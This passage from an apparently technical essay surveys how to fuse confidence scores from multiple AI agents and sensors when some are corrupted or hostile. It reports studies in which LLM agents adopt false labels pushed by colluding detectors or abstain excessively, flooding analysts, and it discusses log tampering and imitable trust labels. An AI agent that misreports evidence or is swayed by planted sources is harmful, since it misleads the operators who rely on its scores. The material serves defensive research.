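The rule requires the streams to be independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, both among compromised machines and among healthy ones. Good streams still tend to agree, because they respond to the same intrusion. If the three streams at 0.8 all repeat one log entry, the second and third add no evidence, and the score should stay at 0.8.

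### Reports that share a source

A system of agents can easily count the same evidence more than once by accident. A coordinating program may send one document to five agents, or pass one agent's summary to another, and then count the replies as separate opinions. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it carries no information about the question beyond what the existing reports contain. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. Formally, the condition is $I(\Theta;Z\mid R)=0$, where $\Theta$ is the unknown truth, $Z$ is the new report, $R$ is the set of existing reports, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

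Bara proves that it is impossible to tell from the reports alone whether a new one repeats an earlier one. If two identical reports each have an accuracy of 0.8, the correct score is 0.8 when one is a copy of the other and 0.94 when they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports gives the same score in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.07 in at least one of them.

Bara had a small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo contained a random error, and the model had to combine three figures to estimate the total. A program then pooled the estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated the estimates as independent, the interval contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases with one estimate, but in only 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo. The additional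 estimates made the interval much narrower without making its centre much more accurate.

The remedy is provenance. The system records which original memo each estimate came from, and pooling gives less weight to estimates that share one. If $\rho$ is the share of an estimate's error variance that it has in common with the others, then $m$ estimates from one memo are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

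independent ones. On separate data, $\rho$ was about 0.33, so 32 estimates should count as 2.8. This kept the intervals' coverage between 85.0% and 94.0%. The remaining shortfall arose because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Once Bara included these shared reading errors, coverage was between 94.0% and 95.3%. By my calculation from the published estimates, $\rho$ is then about 0.81, and 32 readings are worth 1.2. That last refinement is weaker evidence than the rest, because the decision to test it came after the simpler correction had fallen short, although its parameters came from separate data.

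Another experiment confirms that dependence caused the problem. When all 16 estimates came from one memo, coverage was 40.0% without provenance and 86.0% with it. When each estimate came from a different memo, coverage was 92.7% with both methods.

A program that merges reports with similar wording can miscount their sources. Bara tested this by changing only the style of the explanations attached to the estimates. This raised the number of sources the program detected by 1.4, while quadrupling the true number raised it by only 0.04. Every similarity threshold either merged different sources or split a single source at least 85% of the time. The rewording was deliberately artificial, so ordinary reports may cause less trouble, but an attacker could reword reports too.

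All these results come from one small model and one kind of synthetic memo, so I don't expect the exact figures to carry over, but the logic should apply to the security agent. If three detectors all read the same login server, they form one stream, and an intruder who edits the server's records changes all three outputs. Correcting the fused score against outcomes doesn't solve this. Suppose half the cases scored 0.985 have three independent streams and half have one stream repeated three times. The correction would lower all of them to about 0.89, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

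Two documents with different recorded origins may still rely on a common source that nobody recorded. Giving independent evidence more weight also gives anyone who wants influence a reason to hide where their report came from. The operator's own software should therefore record what each agent read, instead of relying on the agents to report it.

Agents' answers also become less independent when the agents talk to each other. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) recommends measuring agreement on the answers they give before they interact. This removes one cause of dependence, but agents that run on the same model can still share errors.

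### When one stream is hostile

In log-odds fusion, one very confident stream can outweigh several others. Suppose two honest streams each give a probability of 0.2 that a machine is compromised, and a hostile one gives 0.99. With a prior of 0.5, the odds are $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14\times 99=6.2$, so the fused score is 0.86. If the hostile stream gave 0.999 instead, the fused score would be 0.98.

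One defence is to limit each stream's odds to a range, say 1:4 to 4:1. The hostile stream then counts as 0.8, and the fused score is 0.2. Another is to take the median, which is also 0.2 here. The table shows the results as the attacker takes over more of the three streams, with honest streams at 0.2 and hostile ones at 0.99.

| Hostile streams | Log-odds, no cap | Odds capped at 4 to 1 | Median |
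|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | above 0.9999 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

Extreme values have little effect on the median as long as most of the streams are honest. Once most are hostile, the attacker can set the median to any value. The median also doesn't rise when streams corroborate each other. Three honest streams at 0.8 have a median of 0.8, so an agent that needs a score of 0.9 to act would not act on them.

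Capping fails more gradually and keeps some of the benefit of agreement. When every stream is at one of the limits, the fused odds are 4^(f − a), where f is the number of streams in favour and a is the number against. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires at least two more streams in favour than against. The drawback is that one uncompromised stream can't reach the threshold alone. If the monitoring software reports known malware with 99.9% confidence and the other two streams are neutral, the capped score is 0.8 and an analyst has to review the case.

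In these examples, a cap stops a hostile stream from reversing the verdict, but not from blocking action. Three honest streams at 0.8 give a combined score of 0.985. If an intruder corrupts one and sets it to 0.01, the capped score is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the agent waits for a person. Adding two more honest streams at 0.8 would bring the score back to 0.985. The cap should apply to each original source rather than each report, because an attacker who controls one source could otherwise get around the cap by generating more reports.

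Learned trust weights are more flexible. The system multiplies each stream's log-odds by a weight that depends on that stream's record. If the hostile stream already has a weight of 0.1, the fused score in the first example is 0.09. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a learned form of this idea, in which training teaches an agent how to use the confidence of the agents before it.

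A record of past behaviour does not protect against a stream that behaves well until the attack. The weights are also only as reliable as the outcomes used to set them. When nobody knows the true outcomes, systems often set each stream's weight by how well it agrees with the others, so a hostile majority can make the honest minority look unreliable. If the two hostile streams in the table have full weight and the honest one has a weight of 0.1, the score is 0.9999, which is higher than without weights. If every stream is compromised, no rule for combining them can recover the truth. A later section covers this case in detail.

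### Corrupted detectors in a cyber investigation

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested several of these rules on recorded network traffic. Three detectors labelled each connection as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, and a fourth could label it only "harmless" or "anomalous". Zhang then made some detectors report the same wrong label, which was "harmless" for an attack and a random kind of attack for a harmless connection. The false reports had confidence values copied from correct ones, so confidence did not reveal which reports were false.

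The table shows accuracy when the same detectors stayed corrupted over a block of connections. Handing a case to a person counts as an error. The two language models are small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | None corrupted | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 100% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
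| Vote weighted by past reliability | 100% | 98% | 53% | 7% |
| Trust learned from agreement | 100% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Conflict-aware check, fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Conflict-aware check, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |

Weighting the detectors almost completely solves the problem of one corrupted detector but fails when two are corrupted. Dawid–Skene, the method in the fourth row, estimates each detector's error rates from how often the detectors agree. When two detectors were consistently wrong in the same way, it estimated their error rates as close to zero. It did better, at 84%, when a different pair was corrupted each time, because no pair could then build up a record of agreement.

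Zhang corrupted one detector and varied only its stated confidence. The models adopted its false label at most 9% of the time, but as its confidence rose, they more often abstained and handed the case over. Qwen2.5-7B abstained in 1% of cases when the wrong detector stated 0.5 and 13% when it stated 0.99. When the detector's confidence was copied from correct reports, the model abstained in 25% to 34% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more often than the 7B model. Persuasion became a serious problem only when three detectors agreed on the false label, which the models then adopted in roughly 40% to 60% of cases.

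Abstention may suit an intruder who wants time. Abstaining can also overwhelm the analysts with cases even when there is no attack. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 63% of the connections on which the honest detectors naturally disagreed, although simple weighted voting was at least 99% accurate on those connections. Zhang estimates that this would create about 2,400 unnecessary cases a day on this network.

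The last two rows of the table show Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV). It works as follows.

1. The detectors vote with equal weights. CAV ignores their stated confidence, because a corrupted tool controls it.
2. CAV measures conflict as the share of detectors that don't support the leading label.
3. It compares the raw traffic data, which the corrupted detectors can't alter, with known examples of each label. The trust score for a label is the distance to the nearest example of any other label, divided by the distance to the nearest example of this one. A value above 1 supports the label.
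4. If more than a quarter of the detectors dissent, or the comparison doesn't support the winning label, CAV takes a closer look. The fixed rule picks whichever of the two leading labels has the higher trust score, provided it is above 1, and otherwise abstains. In the other version, a language model decides.

CAV does well mainly because of step 3, the comparison with known examples, which was correct in every test case when used alone. The experiment therefore partly shows the benefit of having a perfect comparison. To test an imperfect one, Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which lowered the comparison's own accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With at most one corrupted detector, CAV then did worse than a weighted vote that included the comparison as a fifth vote, and it sometimes overruled four correct detectors. With two or more corrupted detectors, CAV did better. The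 best design therefore depends on whether the operator trusts the detectors or the comparison more.

Letting a language model make the final decision introduced errors. In an earlier version of CAV, the model adopted the corrupted label in 307 cases. The comparison favored the right label in all of them, but the model cited it as support for the wrong label in 88%. The fixed rule, which used the same number from the comparison, never made this mistake. The model was clearly more useful than the rule only when three detectors were corrupted, where the rule often abstained.

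The corrupted detectors didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who disguised the traffic instead of tampering with the detectors would mislead three of them and the comparison at once, because they all use the same raw data. The traffic comes from a laboratory network in 2017, and Zhang warns that the detectors would be less accurate in real use than their near-perfect results suggest.

### Trust between agents that see the same scene

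Cameras and laser scanners have an advantage over text reports because a system can work out what each one should have seen. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), four agents (vehicles or fixed sensors) at a simulated street crossing send lists of the objects they detect to a central computer. The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) compares each list with the combined picture and uses laser data to work out which objects were hidden from that agent. MATE lowers its trust estimate for an agent that misses an object it should have seen, or reports one that others should have seen but didn't.

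MATE keeps two running counts per agent, $\alpha$ for evidence in its favour and $\beta$ for evidence against, and the agent's average trust is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. An agent with counts of 8 and 2 has a trust of 0.80. One fully confirmed object raises this to 9/11, or 0.82. MATE can give contradictions extra weight. With a weight of 3, one full contradiction would instead lower the trust from 0.80 to 8/13, or 0.62. Armstrong's proof, described earlier, shows that such unequal weighting biases an estimate of accuracy. The bias is deliberate here, but it means MATE's trust value is not a calibrated probability. The computer uses the value to reduce the agent's influence on the estimated positions, and it flags or removes objects with low trust.

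In one scene, an attacker made one of the four agents report stationary objects that weren't there, and MATE removed 94% of the additional error the attack caused. In another, two agents reported false objects that moved at random, and MATE removed 76%. This looks better than the voting in Zhang's study, which failed when half the detectors were corrupted, but the attacks were easier to counter. Zhang's corrupted detectors all gave the same false result, whereas nothing suggests that the two agents' false objects matched. Hallyburton and Pajic name coordinated attackers as a weakness.

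The tests of MATE also assume that the central computer is trustworthy and that agents report their fields of view honestly. An agent that lies about its field of view could claim that a real object was hidden from it. The attacker is otherwise strong, an insider with valid cryptographic keys. MATE also needs several agents with overlapping views, because it can't judge an object that only one agent can see.

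*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) applies cross-checks at sea. An uncrewed boat detects ships with a camera, with radar, and through AIS, the radio messages in which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. The system adds a fixed amount to a contact's confidence score for each check the contact passes and subtracts the same amount for each check it fails. The checks are whether another sensor also shows the ship, whether the positions match, and whether the radar echo fits the size broadcast over AIS, which makes it hard for a small buoy to pass as an oil tanker.

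The researchers collected data off Plymouth, England, and simulated attacks on that data. The table gives the mean squared loss, which is a Brier score.

| Situation | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Small changes to the image that create false radar and AIS contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| A printed or digital patch that fools the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on such patches) |
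| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | not tested |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | not tested |

Cross-checks completely defeated the attacks that touched one stream, but were far less effective when false contacts could support each other. Walter and colleagues write that the defence improves as the number of false signals grows, but their figures show improvement only from three false signals to five, and the defence does much worse against either number than against one. A single false signal has nothing to confirm it, whereas several may happen to match. The tests also assume that false radar echoes of the right size are hard to produce.

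All three detection models also depend on the same screen image, which displays the camera, radar and AIS data together. An attacker who can alter that image can affect the data from every stream, even though the sensors are physically separate. Compressing the image reduced this attack's effect more than comparing the streams did, though Walter and colleagues point out that compression can also erase small, distant ships.

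Fixed additions have the same problem here as in Triage Warden. The paper's example adjustment is 0.3, so a contact at 0.4 that passes two checks reaches 1. The result can also depend on when the program limits the score to 1. A contact at 0.9 that passes two checks and fails the last ends at 0.7 if the program applies the limit after every step, but at 1 if it applies it only at the end. The paper gives one version in its algorithm and the other in its formula. With a threshold of 0.9, the two versions would lead to different actions.

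### Lowering the score when sources disagree

A simpler safeguard needs no model of the sensors or the attacker. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) have several agents check a claim and lower the confidence when the agents disagree about the facts. Suppose five agents all give one claim a score of 0.8, while four give a second claim 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.2. Both claims average 0.8, but subtracting the standard deviation, one simple way to penalize disagreement, leaves the first at 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.5.

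Kostka and Chudziak then use past cases to choose a threshold that limits the expected share of false claims among those the system accepts. With the limit at 2%, the penalty improves the ranking enough for the system to accept 71.7% of the true claims, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

The disagreement penalty can't detect an error that all the agents share. In the last section's debate experiment, three agents had read the same misleading sentence, and their agreement made matters worse. If they had all stated 0.95, the penalty would have been zero. A single hostile agent can also force a case onto a person just by disagreeing. An operator who sees the score fall needs to know whether one agent caused it, and can check by removing each agent's report in turn and recomputing the score.

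## Tracing a score to the evidence that moved it

An operator can't tell from past cases alone which input moved a score. Suppose the network sensor raised an alarm in nine out of ten cases where the security agent's score was high. If the agent reads only the monitoring software on the machine, the sensor has no influence on the score. Its alarms accompany high scores because intruders set off both the sensor and the software.

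To find a cause, the operator has to intervene, which means changing one input, keeping the others as they were, and computing the score again. The change can take several forms:

- Removing the input gives the score the agent would have reached without it.
- Replacing it with a chosen value, such as a normal reading, gives the score the agent would have reached if the input had said something else.
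- Randomising it, for example with readings from other cases, measures how much the agent relies on the input being informative.

In the last section's example, two honest streams gave a probability of 0.2 that a machine was compromised, a hostile stream gave 0.99, and adding their log-odds produced a fused score of 0.86. Removing one stream at a time gives the following:

| Streams used | Fused score | Effect of the missing stream |
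|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.86 | |
| Without the hostile stream | 0.06 | +0.80 |
| Without one honest stream | 0.96 | −0.10 |

The hostile stream caused the high score. If the operator replaces its reading with an honest 0.2 instead of removing it, the score falls to 0.02.

Removing a stream means dropping its term from the sum. Setting its score to 0.5 has the same effect only when the prior is 0.5, since a stream with no evidence scores the same as the prior. When a language model computes the score, the operator also needs to repeat the unchanged request to get a baseline, as in the attack tests.

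After changing an input to a long task, the operator can rerun the agent from that point or keep the later steps as recorded and recompute only the final score. A rerun captures all the consequences of the change, including any different records the agent looks up, while recomputing the score captures only the input's direct effect. A rerun needs a copy of the system, since the agent might otherwise isolate real machines again.

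### Copies and backups

Removing one input at a time can miss an influence completely. Suppose three reports repeat the same log entry, and the agent correctly counts them as one source and assigns a score of 0.8. Removing any one report leaves the score at 0.8, so each seems to have no effect, but removing all three lowers the score to the prior of 0.5.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. If $v(S)$ is the score computed from a set of inputs $S$, the value of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

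$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

Each copy comes first in a third of the orders, where it raises the score by 0.3, and adds nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.1, and the three values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

Shapley values always add up in this way, while the effects of single removals usually don't. In the table, the removal effects sum to 0.60, but the score rose only 0.36 above the prior. The Shapley values are 0.68 for the hostile stream and −0.16 for each honest one, which sum to 0.36. With this method of fusion, though not with a language model, the operator could also read each stream's contribution in log-odds, where it is the same whichever other streams are present. The hostile stream adds 4.60 and each honest one subtracts 1.39.

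An attacker could distort Shapley values by copying evidence. Thirty copies of one log entry would get 0.01 each, and an operator who looks only at the largest values would miss them. Copying can also increase a source's total credit. If two independent sources each give 0.8, the fused score is 0.94 and each source gets 0.22. If the first source appears as three reports and the operator computes a value for each report, its total rises to 0.26 and the other source's falls to 0.18, although the score hasn't changed. The operator should therefore group reports by provenance and remove or add each source as a whole.

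The calculation also requires a score for every subset of the inputs, which is 256 scores for eight inputs and over a million for twenty. With many inputs, the operator can average over a random sample of orders instead.

An input can also have no visible effect because a better one overrides it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a travel agent booking luggage. The user has just authorised two bags, but an old stored preference says four. The small model Qwen3-4B books two. Without the current authorisation it books four, and without either statement it books two again. A test on the complete input would probably show the old preference to be harmless, even though it determines the action when the authorisation is missing.

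The same pattern occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons on four open-weight models. Each time, the model chose the right action with all the evidence, the wrong action when one valid piece was removed, and the right action again when the competing evidence was also removed. This matters for a security agent because an intruder may be able to delete a valid record and leave a misleading one.

Shapley values may not be worth the extra computation for finding such cases. In the same audit, a measure based on them predicted which actions would change when the competing evidence was removed, with an AUROC of 0.81. A simpler measure, the size of the change in the model's score, reached 0.85, and combining the two reached 0.87. An operator could reasonably start with group removals and use Shapley values only for cases those leave unexplained.

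### Hiding or randomising another agent's confidence

One agent's confidence score is often an input to the next agent. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tested how much this input matters in a system called MASCAL. In one arrangement, an upstream agent answers part of a question and passes on its answer, its reasons and the probability that it is right. A downstream agent can then search for more evidence before giving the final answer and its own confidence. In the other, the upstream agent answers the whole question and the downstream agent reviews the answer.

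After training, the researchers hid the upstream confidence or replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 1, and left the rest of the report unchanged. Each cell gives the final accuracy, then the Brier score of the final confidence.

| Task | Original confidence | Hidden | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, one upstream report | 59.0% / 0.19 | 50.0% / 0.30 | 49.3% / 0.31 |
| Search, two upstream reports | 61.5% / 0.19 | 55.0% / 0.33 | 54.8% / 0.36 |
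| Review of logic answers | 76.6% / 0.15 | 76.3% / 0.22 | 73.9% / 0.25 |
| Review of maths answers | 78.7% / 0.08 | 77.4% / 0.16 | 73.1% / 0.26 |

On the search tasks, hiding the confidence removed most of its benefit. A similar system trained without a confidence signal scored 47.5% with one report and 54.8% with two.

In the maths review tasks, hiding the confidence score lowered the reviewer's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while replacing it with random values lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. The reviewer can apparently judge a solution on its content when it has no score, but a wrong score misleads it. Someone who only tested hiding the score might therefore conclude, wrongly, that the reviewer ignores it.

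The downstream agent also searched more and revised more answers when the upstream confidence was low. Alone, this is weak evidence of influence, because a hard question could lower the upstream agent's confidence and separately make the downstream agent search more. But the interventions changed the confidence score while the question stayed the same, so the question's difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

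The drops in the table probably understate what a hostile agent could do. Random confidence values are high only some of the time, whereas an attacker who controlled the upstream agent could attach high confidence to every wrong answer.

During training, MASCAL also takes a finished response, hides the upstream confidence, and recalculates the probability of each token. Tokens whose probability changes a lot depended on that confidence, so training gives them more weight. Without this weighting, accuracy on the search tasks fell by about four points. An operator with access to token probabilities could use the same comparison to find the step at which a suspicious input influenced an agent, without running the task again.

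### Moving activations between runs

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and observes how the output changes.

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this method on an agent that searches for evidence and then answers. The agent states its confidence once after the last search and again after writing the answer. In runs with a wrong answer, the researchers replaced the activations at one position with the average from runs with a right answer. They then measured the change in the final confidence, which the model gives as a digit from 1 to 9.

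Patching the last token of the earlier confidence statement raised the final confidence by up to 0.363 of a digit, compared with at most 0.073 for the last token of the answer. The effect was significant in all eight layers tested for the confidence statement, but in only one for the answer. The final confidence therefore seems to depend more on what the model had computed before answering than on the answer itself. If so, asking for a second confidence score after the answer would add little as a check. In the same model, the final score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, since the model gave the digit 9 an average probability of 0.57 for both.

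A third of a digit is a small shift. The activations at the earlier position may also contain much of what the model gathered from its searches, so the experiment doesn't show that the model copies the earlier number itself. Replacing only the number in the text, as MASCAL's test did, would test this more directly. Training results also suggest that the link is partial. When Xu and colleagues rewarded only the earlier confidence for being accurate, the ECE stayed high at 0.46, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. Adding a small reward for the final confidence lowered it to 0.26. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and patching requires access to read and change a model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

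### Which agent could do the most damage

The interventions so far explain a decision or test that has already happened. A designer may also want to know in advance which agent would be most dangerous if an attacker controlled it. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues define a score for this in *Causal Impact Analysis for Asynchronous Decision Making*. In their model, agents repeatedly make observations and send their beliefs to a fusion centre, which takes a weighted average of the log-odds and sends the result back. Without interference, the centre eventually assigns probability 1 to the truth.

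The intervention fixes one agent's belief permanently and lets the others continue. The agent's causal impact is 1 minus the probability that the centre then gives to the truth. With two possible answers and every agent reporting each time, the impact of agent $m$ is

$$C_m=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\mu_m(\text{false})}{\mu_m(\text{true})}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\pi_m}\sum_{k\neq m}\pi_k d_k\Big).$$

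Here $\mu_m$ is the fixed belief, $\pi_k$ is the weight the centre gives to agent $k$, and $d_k$ is how strongly, on average, one observation by agent $k$ favours the truth. Suppose four agents have equal weights and $d_k=0.5$ each. If one of them gets stuck at even odds, its impact is 0.18. If that agent had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, its impact would be 0.32. With equal weights and a fixed belief of 99 to 1 in favour of the false answer, its impact would be 0.96.

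In practice, agents don't always report, so the effect of a false belief depends on whether the centre sends its updates to every agent or only to those that have just reported. If it updates every agent, the log-odds of a false belief count in proportion to how often the agent holding it reports. An agent that reports half the time and holds a false belief at 99 to 1 then has the same influence as one that always reports and holds it at about 10 to 1. If the centre updates only the agents that have just reported, the false belief counts in full, but the honest agents' evidence also counts for more. Sending updates to everyone is therefore safer against extreme lies but less safe against moderate errors.

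A simulation with 12 agents agreed closely with the formulas. These results cover only a model in which the designer knows how informative each agent is and the hostile agent never changes its belief. They don't cover an intruder that reports honestly for weeks, as a real one might.

### A causal graph of the network

A causal graph can also describe how events on a network lead to one another. Such a graph helps an agent judge whether a reading is plausible, rather than find what moved a score. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system called C-MADF that is based on this idea and works in four steps.

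1. An algorithm learns the graph from past records. It removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once certain others are held fixed, and then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can.
2. The system turns the graph into a plan of permitted steps. The agent can't go straight from a first alert to declaring the threat dealt with, because it has to collect evidence in between.
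3. Two policies propose the next step. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence.
4. If the policies disagree too much, a person decides. The same happens if a composite score for the clarity, completeness and confidence of the explanation is too low.

The graph could expose some false readings because they lack their usual cause. For example, a sensor might report heavy traffic from a machine that is running no programs. But the graph comes from observed records, not interventions, so its arrows depend on the algorithm's assumptions. An attacker who tampers with those records may also be able to change the graph.

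On CICIoT2023, a public set of laboratory network traffic, C-MADF raised a false alarm on 1.8% of harmless cases and detected 96.1% of attacks. Three other detectors had false alarm rates of 8.4% to 11.2% and detected fewer attacks. C-MADF's false alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal graph, 21.2% without the cautious policy, and 25.1% without the threat-stopping policy. The parts depend on each other, since every reduced version had a higher false alarm rate than the three other detectors.

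These results support a claim about false alarms on one dataset. The paper defines an attack that alters the network's records, but its results tables include no figures for that attack or for the calibration of the composite score. The published rates imply that roughly 85% of the test cases were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, about two thirds of C-MADF's alarms would be false. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared blind spots could keep the two policies from disagreeing, and call for tests on real operational logs.

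### Whether the source was allowed to count

An operator who has found the input that moved a score still doesn't know whether that input should have affected it. Checking whether the input was allowed to affect the score requires a different method from checking whether the input is true.

| Question | How to answer it | The hostile stream |
|---|---|---|
| Did it move the score? | Change the input and recompute | Yes, from 0.06 to 0.86 |
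| Was its source allowed to? | Compare it with the operator's rules | Yes, it is an approved sensor |
| Was it true? | Check it against independent evidence | No |

An unapproved source can also be right. An anonymous email may correctly report that a machine is compromised, but a company may still not want the email to trigger an automatic shutdown.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* tests whether models follow such rules. Whether a source is allowed to influence a decision depends on the exact decision. For example, an outdated contact record may have no bearing on whether to send an email, but it shouldn't determine who receives the email. The audit therefore evaluates the choice of tool and each detail of the action separately. Its main intervention changes only a label that marks a statement's source as trusted or untrusted, while keeping the statement's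 wording and position the same.

Across 450 tasks, changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right action and in 1.7% when it supported it. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the decisions and made 1.2% wrong that had been right.

Labeling a competing statement untrusted removed only about half of its influence on the model, less than it should have. The statement lowered the model's support for the right action, measured as the sum of the log-odds of the action's tokens, by 2.08 when it was labeled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labeled untrusted. Giving the models an explicit policy on which sources count cut the error rate when the competing statement was untrusted from 14.9% to 9.5%. One model improved by 18 points, while another showed no detectable benefit.

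These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't indicate how often deployed agents go wrong. The labels were also plain text in the prompt, so an attacker could imitate them. A real system could instead enforce the rule outside the model, for example by withholding unapproved sources from the part that decides. It can also be unclear what evidence is permitted. When three outside experts relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels only 79% of the time.

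### When the records are wrong

All these methods require the operator to still have the inputs the agent actually used. If the intruder can edit the logs afterwards and deletes the hostile stream's reading, recomputing the score gives 0.06 instead of the 0.86 the agent acted on, which reveals the tampering. But if they swap the names of the hostile stream and an honest one, the recomputed score is still 0.86, and the change in score is attributed to the honest stream. Each stream's readings should therefore go to storage that neither the agent nor the other streams can change.

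*Adversarial Evidence-Plane Robustness for Bounded Agent Assurance* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested how deliberate damage to the evidence affects conclusions about an agent. It applied 14 kinds of damage to each of three sets of records for which the truth was known, giving 42 cases. There were three questions to answer in each case: whether the agent had deviated from what it was supposed to do, which actions it had taken, and where its containment had held or failed.

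Of the 126 resulting conclusions, 56 were exactly as strong as the surviving evidence allowed and 47 were more cautious than necessary. The other 23, or 18%, were false conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Nineteen of those concerned the sequence of actions, which an operator needs to trace a score. In the most common fault, the procedure treated all the evidence as ineligible because one part was damaged. Two of the 23 may be scoring errors. The study used preselected attacks and the same three sets of records throughout, so 18% is not an estimate of how often a real investigation would fail.

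## Working out the highest confidence the evidence can justify

An operator who has traced a score to the evidence behind it still has to judge whether that evidence justifies a score that high. Suppose the security agent's only evidence about a machine is whether a sensor has raised an alarm. Half of the machines it examines are compromised. The sensor raises an alarm on 95% of the compromised machines and 5% of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 machines of each kind, that makes 950 real alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm justifies a confidence of 0.95 that the machine is compromised. By the same calculation, the absence of an alarm justifies a confidence of 0.05.

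A better model or a longer analysis can't improve on these numbers, because the alarm is the agent's only evidence. Any evidence, however complicated, limits confidence in the same way.

### Why a better formula can't raise the limit

Let $Y$ be 1 if the machine is compromised and 0 if it is healthy, and let $E$ be all the evidence the agent has. Write $\eta(e)=\Pr(Y=1\mid E=e)$ for the probability that the machine is compromised given evidence $e$. If the agent reports some other function of the evidence, $s(e)$, averaging the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty over all the evidence gives

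$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(E)-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(E)(1-\eta(E))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(s(E)-\eta(E))^2\big].$$

The first term on the right depends only on the evidence. The second is zero when $s=\eta$ and positive otherwise, so the best confidence score is the probability of the outcome given the evidence. In the example, the first term is $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$, which is the lowest expected Brier score that any confidence score based on the alarm alone can have.

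The same probability limits how high a calibrated score can be. If an agent scores machines using only the alarm, the share of compromised machines in any group with the same score is a weighted average of 0.95 and 0.05, so it can't exceed 0.95. A score of 0.98 would be calibrated only if 98% of the machines that received it were compromised. Any score above 0.95 is therefore overconfident on average.

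More processing doesn't help either. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, applies whenever a score $S$ is computed from $E$ alone, with or without some added randomness. Once $E$ is known, $S$ reveals nothing more about $Y$, so $I(Y;S\mid E)=0$, where $I$ is mutual information as before. The information that $E$ and $S$ together carry about $Y$ can be split in two ways:

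$$I(Y;E)+I(Y;S\mid E)=I(Y;S)+I(Y;E\mid S).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(Y;S)\le I(Y;E)$. Settling whether the machine is compromised would take 1 bit of information, and the sensor supplies 0.71 bits. A language model that reads the alarm and then states a confidence still has at most 0.71 bits, however much analysis it writes in between.

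A more capable model can still get closer to the limit set by everything available to it, while a weaker one may stay far below. For example, the stronger model may know from its training that the sensor often misfires during backups, and so use a backup record that the weaker model would ignore. But that knowledge and that record are part of the evidence, so they belong in $E$.

Processing can also lose information. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens with web search. The search tool returns titles, snippets and links, which may be partial or only loosely relevant. If the agent rewrites them as a clean summary, those weaknesses are no longer visible, and the next step may rely on the summary more than the snippets justify.

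*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to debates between copies of a model. If each round depends only on what the agents wrote in the round before, information about the original evidence can't increase from one round to the next. The theorem doesn't cover debates in which the agents can reread the evidence in every round. In Shin's tests on fact-checking questions, one debate format kept 88% of the accuracy achieved without debate, but a measure of how well the evidence supported the individual claims fell by 43%. A procedure that kept returning to the evidence recovered 98% of that support. Rereading can recover information lost in the discussion, but it can't add information that the documents don't contain.

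### How fabricated alarms lower the limit

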